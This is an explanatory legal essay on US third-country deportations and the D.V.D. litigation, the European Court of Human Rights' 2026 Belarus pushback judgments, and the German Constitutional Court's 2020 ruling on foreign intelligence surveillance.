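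A gay Guatemalan man whom the courts call O.C.G. told an immigration judge that men in Mexico had raped him and held him for ransom, and asked whether the government might send him there. The judge said it could not, because O.C.G. was from Guatemala, and granted him protection against return to Guatemala. Two days later, officers put him on a bus to Mexico and told him his destination on the way. Mexico promptly sent him back to Guatemala, where he went into hiding.

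### The March 2025 guidance

On 24 March 2025 a Justice Department lawyer told the Supreme Court, in another case, that the government would have to tell a person which third country it had chosen and let him raise a fear of torture or persecution there. Six days later the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, signed a guidance memorandum that differed from that position. *Appendix in Support of Response in Opposition* (Cruce-Haag, 2025) reproduces the memorandum.

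Suppose the government wants Ghana to take the man from Mali. Officials first check whether Ghana has given a diplomatic assurance that people deported from the United States will not face persecution or torture. If it has, and the State Department finds the assurance credible, officials may deport him "without the need for further procedures". They do not have to tell him where he is going or that an assurance exists. A government lawyer confirmed in court that officials could change a man's destination to Honduras at six in the morning and have him on a plane fifteen minutes later.

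If there is no credible assurance, an officer must tell him that he is going to Ghana but does not ask whether he is afraid, so he has to bring it up himself. If he does, an asylum officer interviews him, usually within 24 hours and sometimes remotely. He must show at this interview that persecution or torture is more likely than not, the same standard as at a full hearing. If he fails, the government deports him. If he succeeds, it can send his case to an immigration court or choose another country and start again. A second memorandum, issued in July 2025, set the usual wait between notice and deportation at 24 hours, or as little as six in urgent cases.

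Noem was against asking because she thought the question prompts false claims. She also thought that accusing a friendly government of torture was so serious that anyone who believed it would say so without being asked. People have a motive to exaggerate when an answer might keep them in the country. But a man who learned yesterday that he is going to Equatorial Guinea may know nothing about its police, and may not know that he has to speak up. Where there is an assurance, even a man with good evidence gets no chance to present it.

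### D.V.D. v. Department of Homeland Security

O.C.G., D.V.D. and two others sued the department on 23 March 2025. The case, named after D.V.D., went to Brian Murphy, a federal trial judge in Boston. On 28 March he temporarily barred third-country deportations without written notice and a chance to object. On 18 April he replaced that order with a preliminary injunction protecting everyone with a final removal order whom the department might send to a country not named in their earlier proceedings. Officials had to give written notice and consider any claim about torture. If they found the fear of torture reasonable, they had to ask for the case to be reopened; otherwise, the person had fifteen days to ask.

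Murphy found that the government "repeatedly violated, or attempted to violate" his orders. In March the military flew at least six people from Guantánamo Bay to El Salvador and Mexico without the required notice. A government lawyer argued that the Department of Defense had carried out the removals and that the order bound only the Department of Homeland Security. UNHCR reads non-refoulement as binding every organ of a state, so it would make no difference which department carried out the removals. Murphy changed his order so that one department could not avoid it by handing people to another.

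The government had also sworn that O.C.G. told officers he was not afraid of Mexico. In May it admitted it had no witness who could confirm this. Murphy ordered the government to bring him back, and it did.

On 20 May officials put eight men on a flight bound for South Sudan after giving them less than sixteen hours' notice, most of it overnight. The injunction covered at least six of them. The State Department was warning Americans not to travel to South Sudan because of crime, kidnapping and armed conflict. Murphy ordered the government to keep the men in its custody while he found out what was happening, and it held them at an American base in Djibouti. He then required at least ten days' notice in future cases.

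The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on 23 June 2025, over the dissents of Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson, and gave no reasons. When Murphy kept protecting the men in Djibouti under his separate order about them, the Court held on 3 July that he could no longer enforce it. Kagan agreed this time. She still thought the June decision was wrong, according to *What the Supreme Court has said about third-country deportations* (Rahman, 2026), but accepted that a judge cannot enforce an injunction the Supreme Court has suspended. The government flew the men to South Sudan within days.

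### The 2026 rulings

In his final judgment on 25 February 2026, Murphy did not hold that third-country deportation is always illegal. On persecution, he relied on the withholding statute, which requires the government to decide, before removing a person, whether that person would be in danger. The danger depends on things such as the person's religion and politics, which an officer cannot judge without hearing from the person.

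For claims about torture, Murphy found less support in the wording of the statutes and turned to the Fifth Amendment. It forbids the government to deprive any "person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and American courts have long applied it to foreigners in the country, including those there illegally. The government replied that people it had never formally admitted have only the procedures Congress gives them. In 2020 the Supreme Court had taken that view of an asylum seeker whom officers caught 25 yards inside the border. Murphy answered that the 2020 case was about whether someone may enter, whereas the plaintiffs before him were contesting only where they would be sent, not their removal orders. On his reading, the right to be heard about torture does not depend on membership, and the United States imposes this limit on itself through its own constitution.

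He declared the guidance unlawful and set it aside, but delayed the effect of his judgment for fifteen days so that the government could appeal. In March a divided panel of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the judgment during the appeal, as Mealey's reports in *1st Circuit Stays Order Largely Barring 3rd-Country Removal Of Noncitizen Class* (2026).

On 18 September the First Circuit upheld most of the judgment on narrower grounds. It found that statutes and regulations already require notice and a real chance to object, so it did not have to decide what the Constitution requires. The judges wrote that a right not to be sent to persecution "means little" if the person doesn't know where he is going. They overturned Murphy's rulings on the order in which the government must try countries because the plaintiffs had no standing to raise the issue.

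The government went back to the Supreme Court six days later. On 29 September the Court suspended Murphy's judgment, again over three dissents, and agreed to hear the case. WVIA's *U.S. Supreme Court sides with Trump administration in third-country deportations* notes that the Court again gave no reasons. The stay lets the policy continue while the case is pending but does not decide whether it is lawful. Watermark Out News' *Advocacy groups file amicus brief in third country deportation case* (2026) is therefore right only for the time being when it calls this a ruling that the policy can continue.

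The stay may mean that the majority expects to side with the government, since judges normally consider whether the side requesting a stay is likely to win. But the majority's doubts could be about the remedy. A federal statute restricts lower courts from ordering the government to stop applying immigration law to a whole class of people, which was a serious objection to the 2025 injunction. The 2026 judgment contained no injunction, though the government says that setting the guidance aside amounts to the same thing.

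The Supreme Court scheduled argument for 9 December 2026, so at the end of November it had not yet heard or decided the case. The two sides disagree about whether immigration statutes require notice and a hearing before a third-country removal, whether the Constitution requires them if the statutes do not, and whether the lower courts had the power to intervene for the whole class.

### From Ghana to Mali

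Rahman summarises the story of Moussa Diawara, a Malian, as the television programme *60 Minutes* told it in October 2026. Diawara had lived in the United States for about 25 years, and an immigration judge had granted him withholding of removal to Mali. American officials deported him to Ghana. Within five days, he said, Ghanaian officials put him on a flight to Mali.

The Department of Homeland Security replied that Ghana had given "diplomatic assurances for his safety" and questioned whether Diawara's fear of persecution was credible. The reply, as Rahman reports it, did not deny that Ghana had sent him on. The department's top lawyer, James Percival, defended third-country removal as a lawful option when a judge has barred a person's return home.

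If his account is accurate, this was chain refoulement. The United States could not lawfully fly him to Mali, but he reached Mali within a week because it flew him to Ghana. Ghana's promise does not excuse the result. Either the promise covered onward removal and Ghana broke it, or it did not cover the main danger he faced. The second is possible under the guidance, which addresses only persecution and torture by the receiving country. Rwanda's 2023 treaty with Britain, by contrast, expressly addressed onward removal.

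The department's doubts about his fear are also a weak defence, because a judge had already examined that fear and accepted it. If officials thought the judge was wrong or that Mali had become safe, they could have asked an immigration judge to end the protection, but deporting him to Ghana let them avoid that hearing.

Diawara's story rests largely on his own word, but others are similar. KJZZ's *Rights groups prepare briefs for Supreme Court hearing over 3rd country deportations* (2026) describes a Honduran pastor in Texas who had had withholding of removal for more than a decade. ICE arrested her at a check-in in the summer of 2026 and deported her to Mexico within days, and she was in Honduras almost immediately afterward. The account comes from a consultant to the plaintiffs' lawyers. In January 2026 the United States sent nine people to Cameroon. Some of them told the *New York Times*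 that officials there urged them to return to their home countries.

Rights groups know of at least 310 people deported to third countries who had protection orders from American judges. That is slightly more than 1 per cent of the third-country deportations the groups have counted, though they may have missed some. The figure also leaves out people who feared the third country itself, who can't be counted as long as officers don't ask deportees about that fear.

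### What a promise is worth

The European Court of Human Rights gave its fullest treatment of diplomatic assurances in *Othman v. United Kingdom* (2012). Omar Othman, better known as Abu Qatada, was a Jordanian cleric whom Britain regarded as a danger to national security. Jordan had convicted him of terrorism in his absence and wanted to retry him. The court accepted that torture was widespread in Jordan but held that deporting him would not breach Article 3, because of what Jordan had promised in a 2005 memorandum with Britain and in later assurances about his case.

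The judges listed eleven questions for testing such a promise. The table groups the main ones.

| Question in *Othman* | Jordan's promise about Othman | A general promise under the March 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Can the court read it, and is it specific? | Yes. It dealt with his detention, his trial and visits to him. | The person does not see it. It need not mention him. |
| Who gave it, and will local officials obey? | Senior officials, with the king's approval | The State Department decides whether it is credible. The person cannot challenge that. |
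| Has the country kept similar promises? | Jordan had long and close relations with Britain. | The guidance does not require officials to check. |
| Can anyone verify that it is being kept? | A Jordanian organisation would visit him in detention. | The guidance does not require monitoring. |
| Has the country mistreated this person before? | He said it had, and the judges took this into account. | Nobody asks him. |
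| Have the sending state's courts examined it? | Yes, after hearing evidence from both sides | The guidance provides for no hearing. |

Under the guidance, neither the deportee nor a judge can find out whether a country's general promise is reliable, though Ghana's or Mexico's might be. The First Circuit noted that the government had not identified which countries had given assurances. A country's record of keeping past promises would matter most now. If Ghana promised to keep Diawara safe and then flew him to Mali, a European judge would give its next promise much less weight.

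American practice used to be closer to *Othman*. Regulations from 1999 let the government rely on an assurance that "an alien" would not face torture if "the alien" were removed. Murphy took the singular to mean that each promise must concern a particular person. The government gave a fair reply to this grammatical argument, which was that a promise covering everyone covers each person. Murphy's better point is that the Convention also covers torture by private groups when officials acquiesce in it. A government can hardly promise to protect a man from a gang or his own family without knowing who he is, even if it can promise that its own police will torture nobody.

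In 2008 another appeals court stopped the deportation of a Coptic Christian named Khouzam to Egypt because he had no chance to challenge Egypt's promise before a neutral decision-maker, even though the government had given him about four months' notice. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had handled only four cases involving such assurances, and that its officials agreed assurances should be specific to the case.

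*Othman* also shows that even a good promise may not be enough to permit a deportation. The Court blocked Othman's deportation on another ground, the risk that Jordan would try him using evidence obtained by torturing other people. Britain and Jordan signed a treaty to deal with this, and he left Britain in July 2013. Jordanian courts acquitted him the following year.

### The government's reasons

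Some countries refuse to take their citizens back. Under a 2001 Supreme Court decision, the government can generally hold a person for only about six months after a removal order if it has no realistic prospect of deporting him. It may have to release someone with a serious criminal record because his country will not issue him a passport. The Solicitor General, John Sauer, told the justices that third-country deportation was "an essential tool" for removing such people, including "some of the worst criminal aliens". According to WVIA, the department complained that Murphy's rulings had led to cancelled flights and delays in deporting people convicted of assault and drug crimes.

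This is a good reason to allow third-country deportations, and nobody in the case denies that the statute permits some of them. It is a weaker reason to deport people without notice, because a man convicted of assault can still be deported after an official has heard why he fears South Sudan. If his fear is reasonable, the delay may be long because an immigration court must then examine it, but in those cases a mistake could kill him.

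The argument also doesn't cover everyone the policy affects. ICE's directive singled out people whom judges had protected, many of whom had lived and worked in the United States for years. Lawyers for the nine people sent to Cameroon say that none had a history of violent crime. Human Rights First's *Court Finds Trump Administration's Third-Country Removal Policy is Unlawful, Vacates the Policy* says the government has also sent people to third countries when their own countries were willing to take them.

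The government also argues that, because foreign relations belong to the executive, judges must accept the executive's decision that a country will not torture a deportee. The government relies on *Munaf v. Geren* (2008), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop American forces in Iraq from handing two American citizens to the Iraqi authorities. But the justices noted that neither man had properly raised a claim under the 1998 Act, and left open what would happen if someone did.

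The diplomatic worry is real, since a country might refuse to take deportees if an American court could publicly call its promises worthless. Courts can reduce that risk by examining sensitive evidence in private, as British judges do in national security cases. Britain let its courts examine Jordan's promises and still deported Othman, but deporting him took eight years from the signing of the memorandum.

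## Refusing migrants sent by a hostile state: the Belarus border

From 2021 Belarus steered migrants towards Poland, Latvia and Lithuania to put pressure on the EU, a tactic that officials and lawyers call the instrumentalisation of migration. The three governments sent many of the migrants back without examining their asylum claims. On 24 November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights held that returning people to a state that uses this tactic does not in itself breach Article 3.

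### The law before the crisis

In September 2015 two Bangladeshi men crossed from Serbia into Hungary and asked for asylum. Hungary kept them in a fenced transit zone for 23 days and never considered why they had left Bangladesh. It rejected their claims because a government decree listed Serbia as a safe country, and officers escorted them back to the border. In *Ilias and Ahmed v. Hungary* (2019) the Court's Grand Chamber, the seventeen judges who decide its most important cases, unanimously found a breach of Article 3.

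The judges accepted that a state may send an asylum seeker to a third country without examining his claim, but it must first check thoroughly, on its own initiative, whether that country would give him access to an adequate asylum procedure. Without that check, the return could end in chain refoulement. Hungary had overlooked signs that Serbia might pass the men on to North Macedonia and Greece. European Law Blog notes that the Court applied the same rule in 2020 in *M.K. and Others v. Poland*, finding that Poland had breached Article 3 by returning asylum seekers to Belarus.

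The Court gave much less protection to people who forced their way in. In August 2014 several hundred people stormed the fences around Melilla, a Spanish city on the Moroccan coast. Spanish officers handcuffed a Malian and an Ivorian who had got over and handed them back to Morocco without asking who they were. A panel of seven judges agreed with the two men that this was collective expulsion, but in *N.D. and N.T. v. Spain* (2020) the Grand Chamber unanimously ruled for Spain. It held that a person who joins a crowd and uses force to enter can lose protection against collective expulsion if the state offered a genuine way to enter legally and he had no good reason for not using it. The men said that Moroccan police kept sub-Saharan Africans from reaching the official border post, but the judges did not hold Spain responsible for that.

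Kamiński (2026), in *Awaiting the European Court of Human Rights’ Judgment on Pushbacks*, notes that the Grand Chamber had already overturned a finding of collective expulsion in a 2016 Italian case, holding that a state need not interview everyone it expels as long as each person has a genuine chance to raise objections. Neither ruling weakened the ban on returning people to ill-treatment, and in the Spanish case the Court said expressly that non-refoulement still applied. A man who climbed a fence could therefore lose his right to an individual expulsion decision through his own conduct but would keep his protection under Article 3.

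### How Belarus used migrants

In mid-2021 Alexander Lukashenko, the ruler of Belarus, announced that his country would no longer stop refugees from travelling west. According to taz's *Urteil zu Pushbacks*, he wanted revenge for EU economic sanctions. Belarus gave tourist visas to people who would not otherwise have gone there, and its security forces took them to the border. When the neighbouring states sent them back, Belarus often refused to let them back in. Some camped between Belarus and the neighbouring state for weeks before Belarus readmitted them and deported them to their home countries.

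Notes from Poland's *Poland, Lithuania and Latvia violated rights of migrants sent back to Belarus* (2026) reports that Belarus encouraged, helped or forced tens of thousands of people to cross the border. Poland, Lithuania and Latvia declared emergencies and for a time restricted the right to seek asylum. Lithuania alone has stopped 26,500 people from entering irregularly since 2021, according to tv3.lt's *Lietuvos ministrai sveikina EŽTT sprendimą dėl migrantų*.

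One well-known group, 32 Afghans, got stuck near the Polish village of Usnarz Górny in August 2021. Polish officers blocked their way forward and Belarusian forces blocked their way back. *Access to the territory and push backs*, an account from the European asylum database AIDA, says they were stranded for weeks without food, water, medical help or shelter, and that Belarus eventually returned them to Afghanistan.

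### The Chișinău Declaration

The Grand Chamber heard the Afghans' case on 12 February 2025, along with one brought by Iraqis against Latvia and one by Cubans against Lithuania. Amnesty International's *European Court of Human Rights to hear landmark pushback cases* (2025) noted that the Court had never ruled on what EU governments called "instrumentalised" migration.

Three months later nine heads of state or government, led by those of Italy and Denmark, published an open letter. BIICL's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration* treats the letter as the start of a campaign to change how the Court handles migration. The signatories thought the Court had stretched the Convention too far, and they wanted more freedom to expel foreign criminals and to respond to hostile states that push migrants across borders. The leaders of Poland, Latvia and Lithuania signed while their countries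 were waiting for judgment on the second of these issues.

On 15 May 2026 the foreign ministers of all 46 Council of Europe states adopted a declaration by consensus in Chișinău, Moldova (summarised in Kanstinger 2026, *Committee of Ministers*). The ministers reaffirmed that Article 3 is absolute, but said the minimum level of severity for a breach should stay "high and constant" so that the article does not restrict expulsions unnecessarily. They added that worse healthcare in the receiving country should prevent a removal only in very exceptional cases.

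The ministers also accepted that states may try "new approaches", provided they meet their Convention obligations. One such approach is the return hub, a centre in a third country for people a European state wants to deport. Entrevue's *Migrants à la frontière* reports that in November 2026 five EU countries announced an agreement with Rwanda on a centre for rejected asylum seekers.

The ministers said that instrumentalised migrants keep the protection of the Convention. But they thought a court could consider how people had tried to cross the border and whether a hostile state had organised the movement.

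The Chișinău Declaration does not bind the Court. It carries political weight, but it neither amends the Convention nor creates enforceable obligations (Needleman 2026, *The Chișinău Declaration*). Lawyers may still cite it in court, according to the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Malta's *Council of Europe adopts Chişinău Declaration on migration and human rights*.

Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, had started the negotiations. In the Council of Europe's *Außenminister der Mitgliedsstaaten des Europarates verabschieden eine politische Erklärung zur Europäischen Menschenrechtskonvention*, he called the resulting declaration a signal of firm support for the Convention and the Court. His view has some merit, since governments that might have threatened to leave instead endorsed the Court's independence. Amnesty International saw the start of a "two-tier" system in which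 migrants have weaker rights than other people, and warned that the declaration could put improper pressure on judges who had not yet decided the Belarus cases. The legal scholar Daniel Thym, writing for Strasbourg Observers, thought the text was more ambiguous than either side acknowledged.

The phrase "high and constant" supports Thym, because a "constant" threshold would be the same for a foreigner facing removal as for a citizen in a police cell. That rules out a separate standard for migrants, although a government can quote "high" to justify a deportation.

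There is no direct evidence that the declaration produced the judgments that followed six months later, and the judges deliberate in secret. Heri (2026) writes in *On Instrumentalizing Migration* that their definition of instrumentalisation is narrower than the ministers', and European Law Blog traces it closely to a 2024 EU regulation. Heri does think the judges meant to accommodate governments' concerns, but they could have learned of those concerns from the governments' own arguments at the hearing.

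### What the judges decided

The Grand Chamber defined instrumentalisation as a situation in which a state outside the Convention encourages, facilitates or forces the movement of foreigners to a member state's border, aiming to destabilise that state or the region. The movement must also be liable to endanger the member state's essential functions, such as keeping order, protecting national security and meeting its obligations under the Convention.

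The judges found that Belarus had organised the crossings for its own political ends, and they distinguished the situation from earlier mass arrivals for that reason. They described it as an attempt to "exploit the Convention" against its purpose, and said that treating human beings as instruments was an affront to the Convention's values.

From this they derived a special rule. As the European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026) summarises it, a state may close its border completely, and removing someone to the instrumentalising state does not *as such* breach Article 3. Before a removal, officials must detect two groups of people:

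- people with evident personal vulnerabilities, for example because of age, ill health or disability
- people who can give specific grounds for fearing death, or ill-treatment serious enough to breach Article 3, if they are sent back, provided that the danger is evident as well as "real and immediate"

Someone who claims to belong to the second group must produce whatever initial evidence can reasonably be expected in the circumstances. General reports about Belarus can support the claim but are not enough on their own. Officials must consider valid reasons for missing evidence, such as taz's example of a person being stuck between the two borders. They do not have to ask whether Belarus has an adequate asylum procedure. European Law Blog quotes the Court as saying that this question "lacks pertinence" when people are returned to the state that instrumentalised migration.

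The Court also held that, for people sent by Belarus, the ban on collective expulsion requires nothing more than Article 3 does. *Hirsi Jamaa* had allowed people whom a state intercepted at sea to invoke that ban to demand individual consideration of their cases.

Only two of the 32 Afghans in the case against Poland confirmed that they wanted to continue, according to Interia's *Europejski Trybunał orzekł w sprawie Polski. Szef BBN zabrał głos, "budzi pytania"*. Warszawa w Pigułce's *Polska naruszyła konwencję migracyjną. Izba Europejskiego Trybunału Praw Człowieka zdecydowała* (2026) reports that the Court found they were outside Polish jurisdiction while in the camp on the Belarusian side. The first applicant crossed into Poland on 20 October 2021, and Poland sent him back the same day. The Court had already issued an interim measure, an urgent instruction given while a case is pending,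 telling Poland not to return him if he was on its territory.

The interim measure put him in the second group, which his own evidence about conditions in the camp would not have done. Poland had no effective procedure for recognising this. The judges unanimously found a breach of Article 3. Poland had also obstructed both applicants' right to bring a case by keeping their lawyers away from them.

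**Latvia.** The 19 applicants were Iraqi Kurds, including three families of four. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *A.R. and Others v. Poland, H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia* (2026), the Court unanimously found that returning the families breached Article 3 but returning the other adults did not. Five young children were evidently vulnerable, and the Court extended the same protection to their parents and an adult sibling because the children depended on them. ABC Color's *TEDH* (2026) adds that several applicants had been stranded in the border zone in the cold and rain with too little shelter and food, which the judges considered degrading. Latvia had also unlawfully detained the children of two families for months.

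**Lithuania.** The four Cubans left their country after the protests of July 2021. According to 14ymedio's *La Justicia europea rechaza una demanda de indemnización de cuatro cubanos*, they described being trapped in a forest, cold and hungry, while guards on both sides abused them. Lithuania returned them six times in ten days in spring 2022. They said they were sometimes returned at gunpoint and had asked for asylum every time.

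Kurier Wileński's *Litwa mówi o historycznym osiągnięciu. Jest wyrok EPTC ws. kryzysu* (2026) reports that Lithuanian officers had established the applicants' identities and country of origin, and that the Court placed none of them in either group. The Court voted eleven to six that there was no breach of Article 3. The majority did not decide whether the Cubans had really asked for asylum each time. It reasoned that even six requests would not have shown that they were individually at risk.

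The Cubans finally entered Lithuania that April, and officials detained them for six months without individual decisions. The Court found the detention unlawful and awarded them €15,000 each. In 2023, Lithuania recognised all four as refugees.

The six dissenters stressed in a joint opinion that the Court's job was to judge Lithuania's conduct, not that of Belarus. The Court also divided eleven to six over an interim measure that had not reached the Lithuanian border guards in time. The majority accepted the government's explanation for the delay, saw no bad faith and found no breach.

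### The same man at two borders

Suppose a healthy 30-year-old Cuban who fears prison at home for joining a protest enters an EU state through a forest and asks for asylum. The guards want to send him back to the neighbouring country he crossed from. Until November 2026, the rules in the left-hand column applied whether or not that country was Belarus.

| | He comes from an ordinary third country | He comes from a state that has instrumentalised migration |
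|---|---|---|
| What must officials look into? | His asylum request, and any risk they know of or ought to know of | Whether he is evidently vulnerable or has a specific basis for claiming danger. Asking for asylum is not enough. |
| How great must the danger be? | A real risk of ill-treatment | An evident, real and immediate risk |
| Who produces the evidence? | He begins. Officials must then dispel any doubts, and the two sides share the work of establishing the facts. | He must produce initial evidence about himself or give a good reason for having none. |
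| Can country reports be enough? | Sometimes, if they show that the country systematically mistreats a group he belongs to | No |
| Must officials check that country's asylum procedure? | Yes, unless they examine his claim to asylum themselves | No |
| What can he expect? | An examination of his own claim, or of what the other country would do with it | Probably an identity check and a return |

The check on the other country's asylum procedure matters most to him because he fears that Belarus will put him on a plane to Havana. He may have no particular reason to think that Belarusian guards will beat him. According to taz, the second group includes people in danger in their home countries, so he can still raise his fear of being sent to Cuba. But he would need evidence about his own situation, and he is unlikely to have any in a forest.

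When Lithuania later examined the four Cubans' claims properly, it decided that they had a well-founded fear of persecution in Cuba. It had therefore returned four refugees, six times, to a country whose asylum system it had no duty to consider. The decision doesn't prove that Belarus would have sent them to Cuba, or that the treatment they faced there was serious enough to breach Article 3.

The Court had a practical reason to drop the check. Belarus would almost certainly fail it, so every asylum seeker Lukashenko sent would be entitled to have an EU state examine their claim, and he could decide how many claims his neighbours had to process. But if Belarus would fail, the people it sends back to their home countries are in more danger, which the check would have revealed.

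### Who claims to have won

Lithuania's justice minister, Rita Tamašunienė, called the ruling a historic achievement. She expects it to help Lithuania's case against Belarus at the International Court of Justice, where Lithuania is seeking more than €200 million. The interior minister, Martynas Katelynas, said officials had to assess a person's vulnerability but that Lithuania would keep turning people back. A Polish deputy minister also declared victory, according to Notes from Poland.

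But Bartosz Grodecki, the head of Poland's National Security Bureau, complained that the Court had condemned Poland at all. He asked whether European human rights law takes enough account of "hybrid attacks", officials' term for hostile acts short of war.

Amnesty International's head of strategic litigation, Mandi Mudarikwa, called the judgments a devastating blow to the protection of human rights at borders. In ERR's *Euroopa Inimõiguste Kohus andis loa migrante Valgevenesse tagasi saata*, she objects that the Court had long refused to let rules of evidence prevent people from being protected from torture. Schmalz (2026), in *Nur ausnahmsweise statt absolut*, writes that a person at the border now needs to be either visibly vulnerable or very well trained and supported in legal matters.

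Her remark accurately describes the Polish case. The first applicant won because lawyers had obtained an interim measure for him; his own evidence would not have been enough. The Cubans also had an interim measure, but it reached the border guards too late to help them. European Law Blog adds that guards in a forest are unlikely to recognise torture survivors, trafficking victims or gay people at risk, because there may be no visible signs.

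### Whether the right is still absolute

European Law Blog calls the new rule a *de facto* derogation. None of the three states had derogated from the Convention, and Article 3 allows no derogation. On this view, the Court gave them much of what a derogation would have, without the usual requirements to notify their measures and show that they are strictly necessary.

The Court replies that states still may not return anyone to a real risk of inhuman treatment, and that only their procedural duties are lighter. This position is reasonable up to a point. No asylum procedure finds everyone who is in danger. States have always had some freedom to decide how long an interview lasts and how many sources an official reads, and nobody thought this made Article 3 a qualified right.

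Whether a state may investigate less depends on its reason for doing so. An official may reasonably spend little time on a man from a country where nobody has reported ill-treatment for decades, because further questions are unlikely to reveal a danger to him. At the Belarus border, the receiving state's reason is the harm that the arrivals may do to it. Lukashenko's motive for bringing a man to the border does not make his guards less likely to beat the man or his government less likely to deport him. If anything, a government that uses people this way can be expected to treat them worse once they are no longer useful.

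The Court rejected similar reasoning in *Saadi*, where it held that the threat a man poses has no bearing on the risk he faces. The 2026 judgments allow security to determine how hard officials must look for that risk. They don't overrule *Saadi*, because they don't weigh security against a known risk. But if an ordinary interview would have revealed the risk to a man, the result for him is the same as if a judge had decided that security outweighed it.

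The words "real and immediate" support the same conclusion. European Law Blog traces them to *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about when the police must protect someone from a private attacker. A demanding test makes sense there, because the police cannot guard everybody and did not create the danger. But since *Soering* the Court has treated removal as the state's own act, and Lithuania itself sent the Cubans to Belarus.

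The best argument for the Court's rule is that it could deter hostile governments from sending migrants. If every person Belarus sends places a heavy duty on the receiving state, other hostile governments will learn to do the same, and they will trap more people in forests. Deterrence might protect those future victims, but the neighbours have been turning people back since 2021 and Belarus had still not stopped three years later. Even if deterrence worked, the government would be exposing one person to ill-treatment to spare others, which an absolute ban is meant to prevent.

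A right can therefore remain absolute while a state's duty to identify the people it protects shrinks, provided that the duty shrinks because there is less danger. The Court's reason was instead a public interest. That interest now overrides the wider protection established in *Ilias and Ahmed*, which required a state to find out what people would face where it sent them. The ban on *knowingly* sending someone to torture is still absolute.

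How much it gives way depends on how "detect" is interpreted. Poland lost partly because it had no effective procedure for detecting people at risk, so a state that drives people back without speaking to them should lose too. A short interview with an interpreter would find many of the people at risk and cost little compared with a full asylum procedure. The Lithuanian judgment is discouraging, since the majority was satisfied even though the officers knew little more than the applicants' names and nationality.

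According to European Law Blog, the Court also did not explain who decides that instrumentalisation has begun, on what evidence, or when it has ended. Any government with a hostile neighbour could benefit from the lighter duties, and a 2024 law already lets Finland turn back asylum seekers whom Russia sends. dpa-AFX's *Menschenrechtsgerichtshof grenzt Schutz bei Pushbacks ein* (2026) reports more than thirty similar cases pending in Strasbourg, which will give the judges a chance to set limits.

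Governments remain bound by other law in the meantime. The EU regulation on instrumentalisation lets member states take longer to register asylum claims and examine nearly all of them in accelerated procedures at the border, under conditions close to detention, but they must still receive claims. Poland's Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights (2026) argued in March that the country's suspension of the right to apply for asylum at the Belarus border breaches that regulation. So a Polish guard who sends a healthy Cuban back into the forest may now comply with Article 3 but still break EU law.

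## Spying on foreigners: German law and AI companies' terms

The people at the Belarus border had reached the states that turned them away, but a state can also read the messages of people who never come near it and never learn what it has done. Unlike the ban on torture, the right to privacy allows restrictions for national security, so lawyers mainly argue about whether a foreigner abroad has the right at all. Germany's constitution protects everyone's messages, though not equally, while the main American surveillance statute protects Americans and people in the United States. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic told the US military which uses of its models it would not allow, and its limit on surveillance followed the American approach.

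### The journalists' case against German intelligence

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), had long intercepted messages between foreigners abroad before parliament passed the first statute specifically governing the practice in 2016. Parliament assumed that the constitution, the Basic Law, did not protect these people. Reporters sans frontières, a press freedom group, challenged the statute together with seven individuals, most of them journalists who covered human rights abuses in conflict zones and authoritarian states. According to EDRi's *German Constitutional Court stops mass surveillance abroad* (2020), the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte and five media organisations filed the complaint.

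The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) describes how the system worked. The BND intercepted cable and satellite traffic itself or made telecommunications companies divert it. Software then tried to remove messages involving Germans or people in Germany by looking for signs such as a German web domain. The BND stored the remaining traffic data, which shows who contacted whom and when, but kept the content of a message only if it matched a search term. About 90 per cent of these terms were identifiers such as email addresses, so the BND could follow one journalist's correspondence. Its staff screened the matches by hand and forwarded about 260 items a day.

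The judges held that fundamental rights bind the BND wherever it works. Article 1(3) of the Basic Law makes those rights binding on parliament, the government and the courts, and does not mention territory. Its drafters wanted comprehensive protection after the Nazi dictatorship. They reserved some rights for Germans, but not the privacy of telecommunications. The judges also found that their ruling did not intrude on other countries, because it restricted only German officials.

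The Basic Law has no condition like the European Convention's "jurisdiction", so the German judges only had to establish that the German state was acting. On surveillance, they reached much the same position as Milanovic, who thinks a state owes its negative duties to everyone, everywhere.

The judges also argued from democracy that fundamental rights bind the state in any decision that can claim to be made on behalf of all citizens. A BND officer who reads a Kenyan journalist's email acts in the German people's name, and so has to respect the limits in their constitution. The Basic Law also requires a statute to name the fundamental rights it restricts. Parliament had not named the privacy of telecommunications because it thought foreigners abroad did not have that right. The judges objected that by leaving it out, Parliament had avoided a public debate about what it was authorising.

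### Where foreigners get less

The BND may collect foreign communications in bulk without suspecting anyone, although German law forbids this for purely domestic ones. The judges accepted this difference because Germany has no police in other countries and few other ways to discover what their governments hide, and because the BND has no power to arrest anyone.

The BND may use the email address of a foreigner abroad as a search term without specific grounds, but not a German's. It also does not have to tell foreigners abroad that it has watched them. The judges thought that telling them could expose the BND's methods and might make their own governments suspicious of them.

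The stated reason for giving Germans special protection was that German officials can more easily take action against them. This reason concerns power more than citizenship, and it makes sense when applied to a Kenyan journalist who will never visit Germany. It no longer holds if the BND passes her messages to a government that can arrest her. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore required the BND to check, before sharing data with a foreign body, that the recipient would handle it in accordance with the rule of law. If there is any sign that sharing could endanger someone, the BND must assess the risk to that person. Foreign intelligence services that receive data automatically must also give assurances about how they will use it. The *Othman* judgment requires similar checks before a state relies on another government's promises in order to deport someone.

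The Basic Law "does not allow for global and sweeping surveillance", according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service’s powers to conduct surveillance* (2020). Parliament had until the end of 2021 to write a new law that defined the purposes of surveillance, limited the amount of data and the regions it came from, and protected the confidential contacts of journalists and lawyers. The BND could keep traffic data for no more than six months. The law also had to provide for oversight by a court-like body, whose decisions would bind the government, and by inspectors who could examine any part of the process. Parliament passed the law in March 2021 and created an Independent Control Council to do both jobs.

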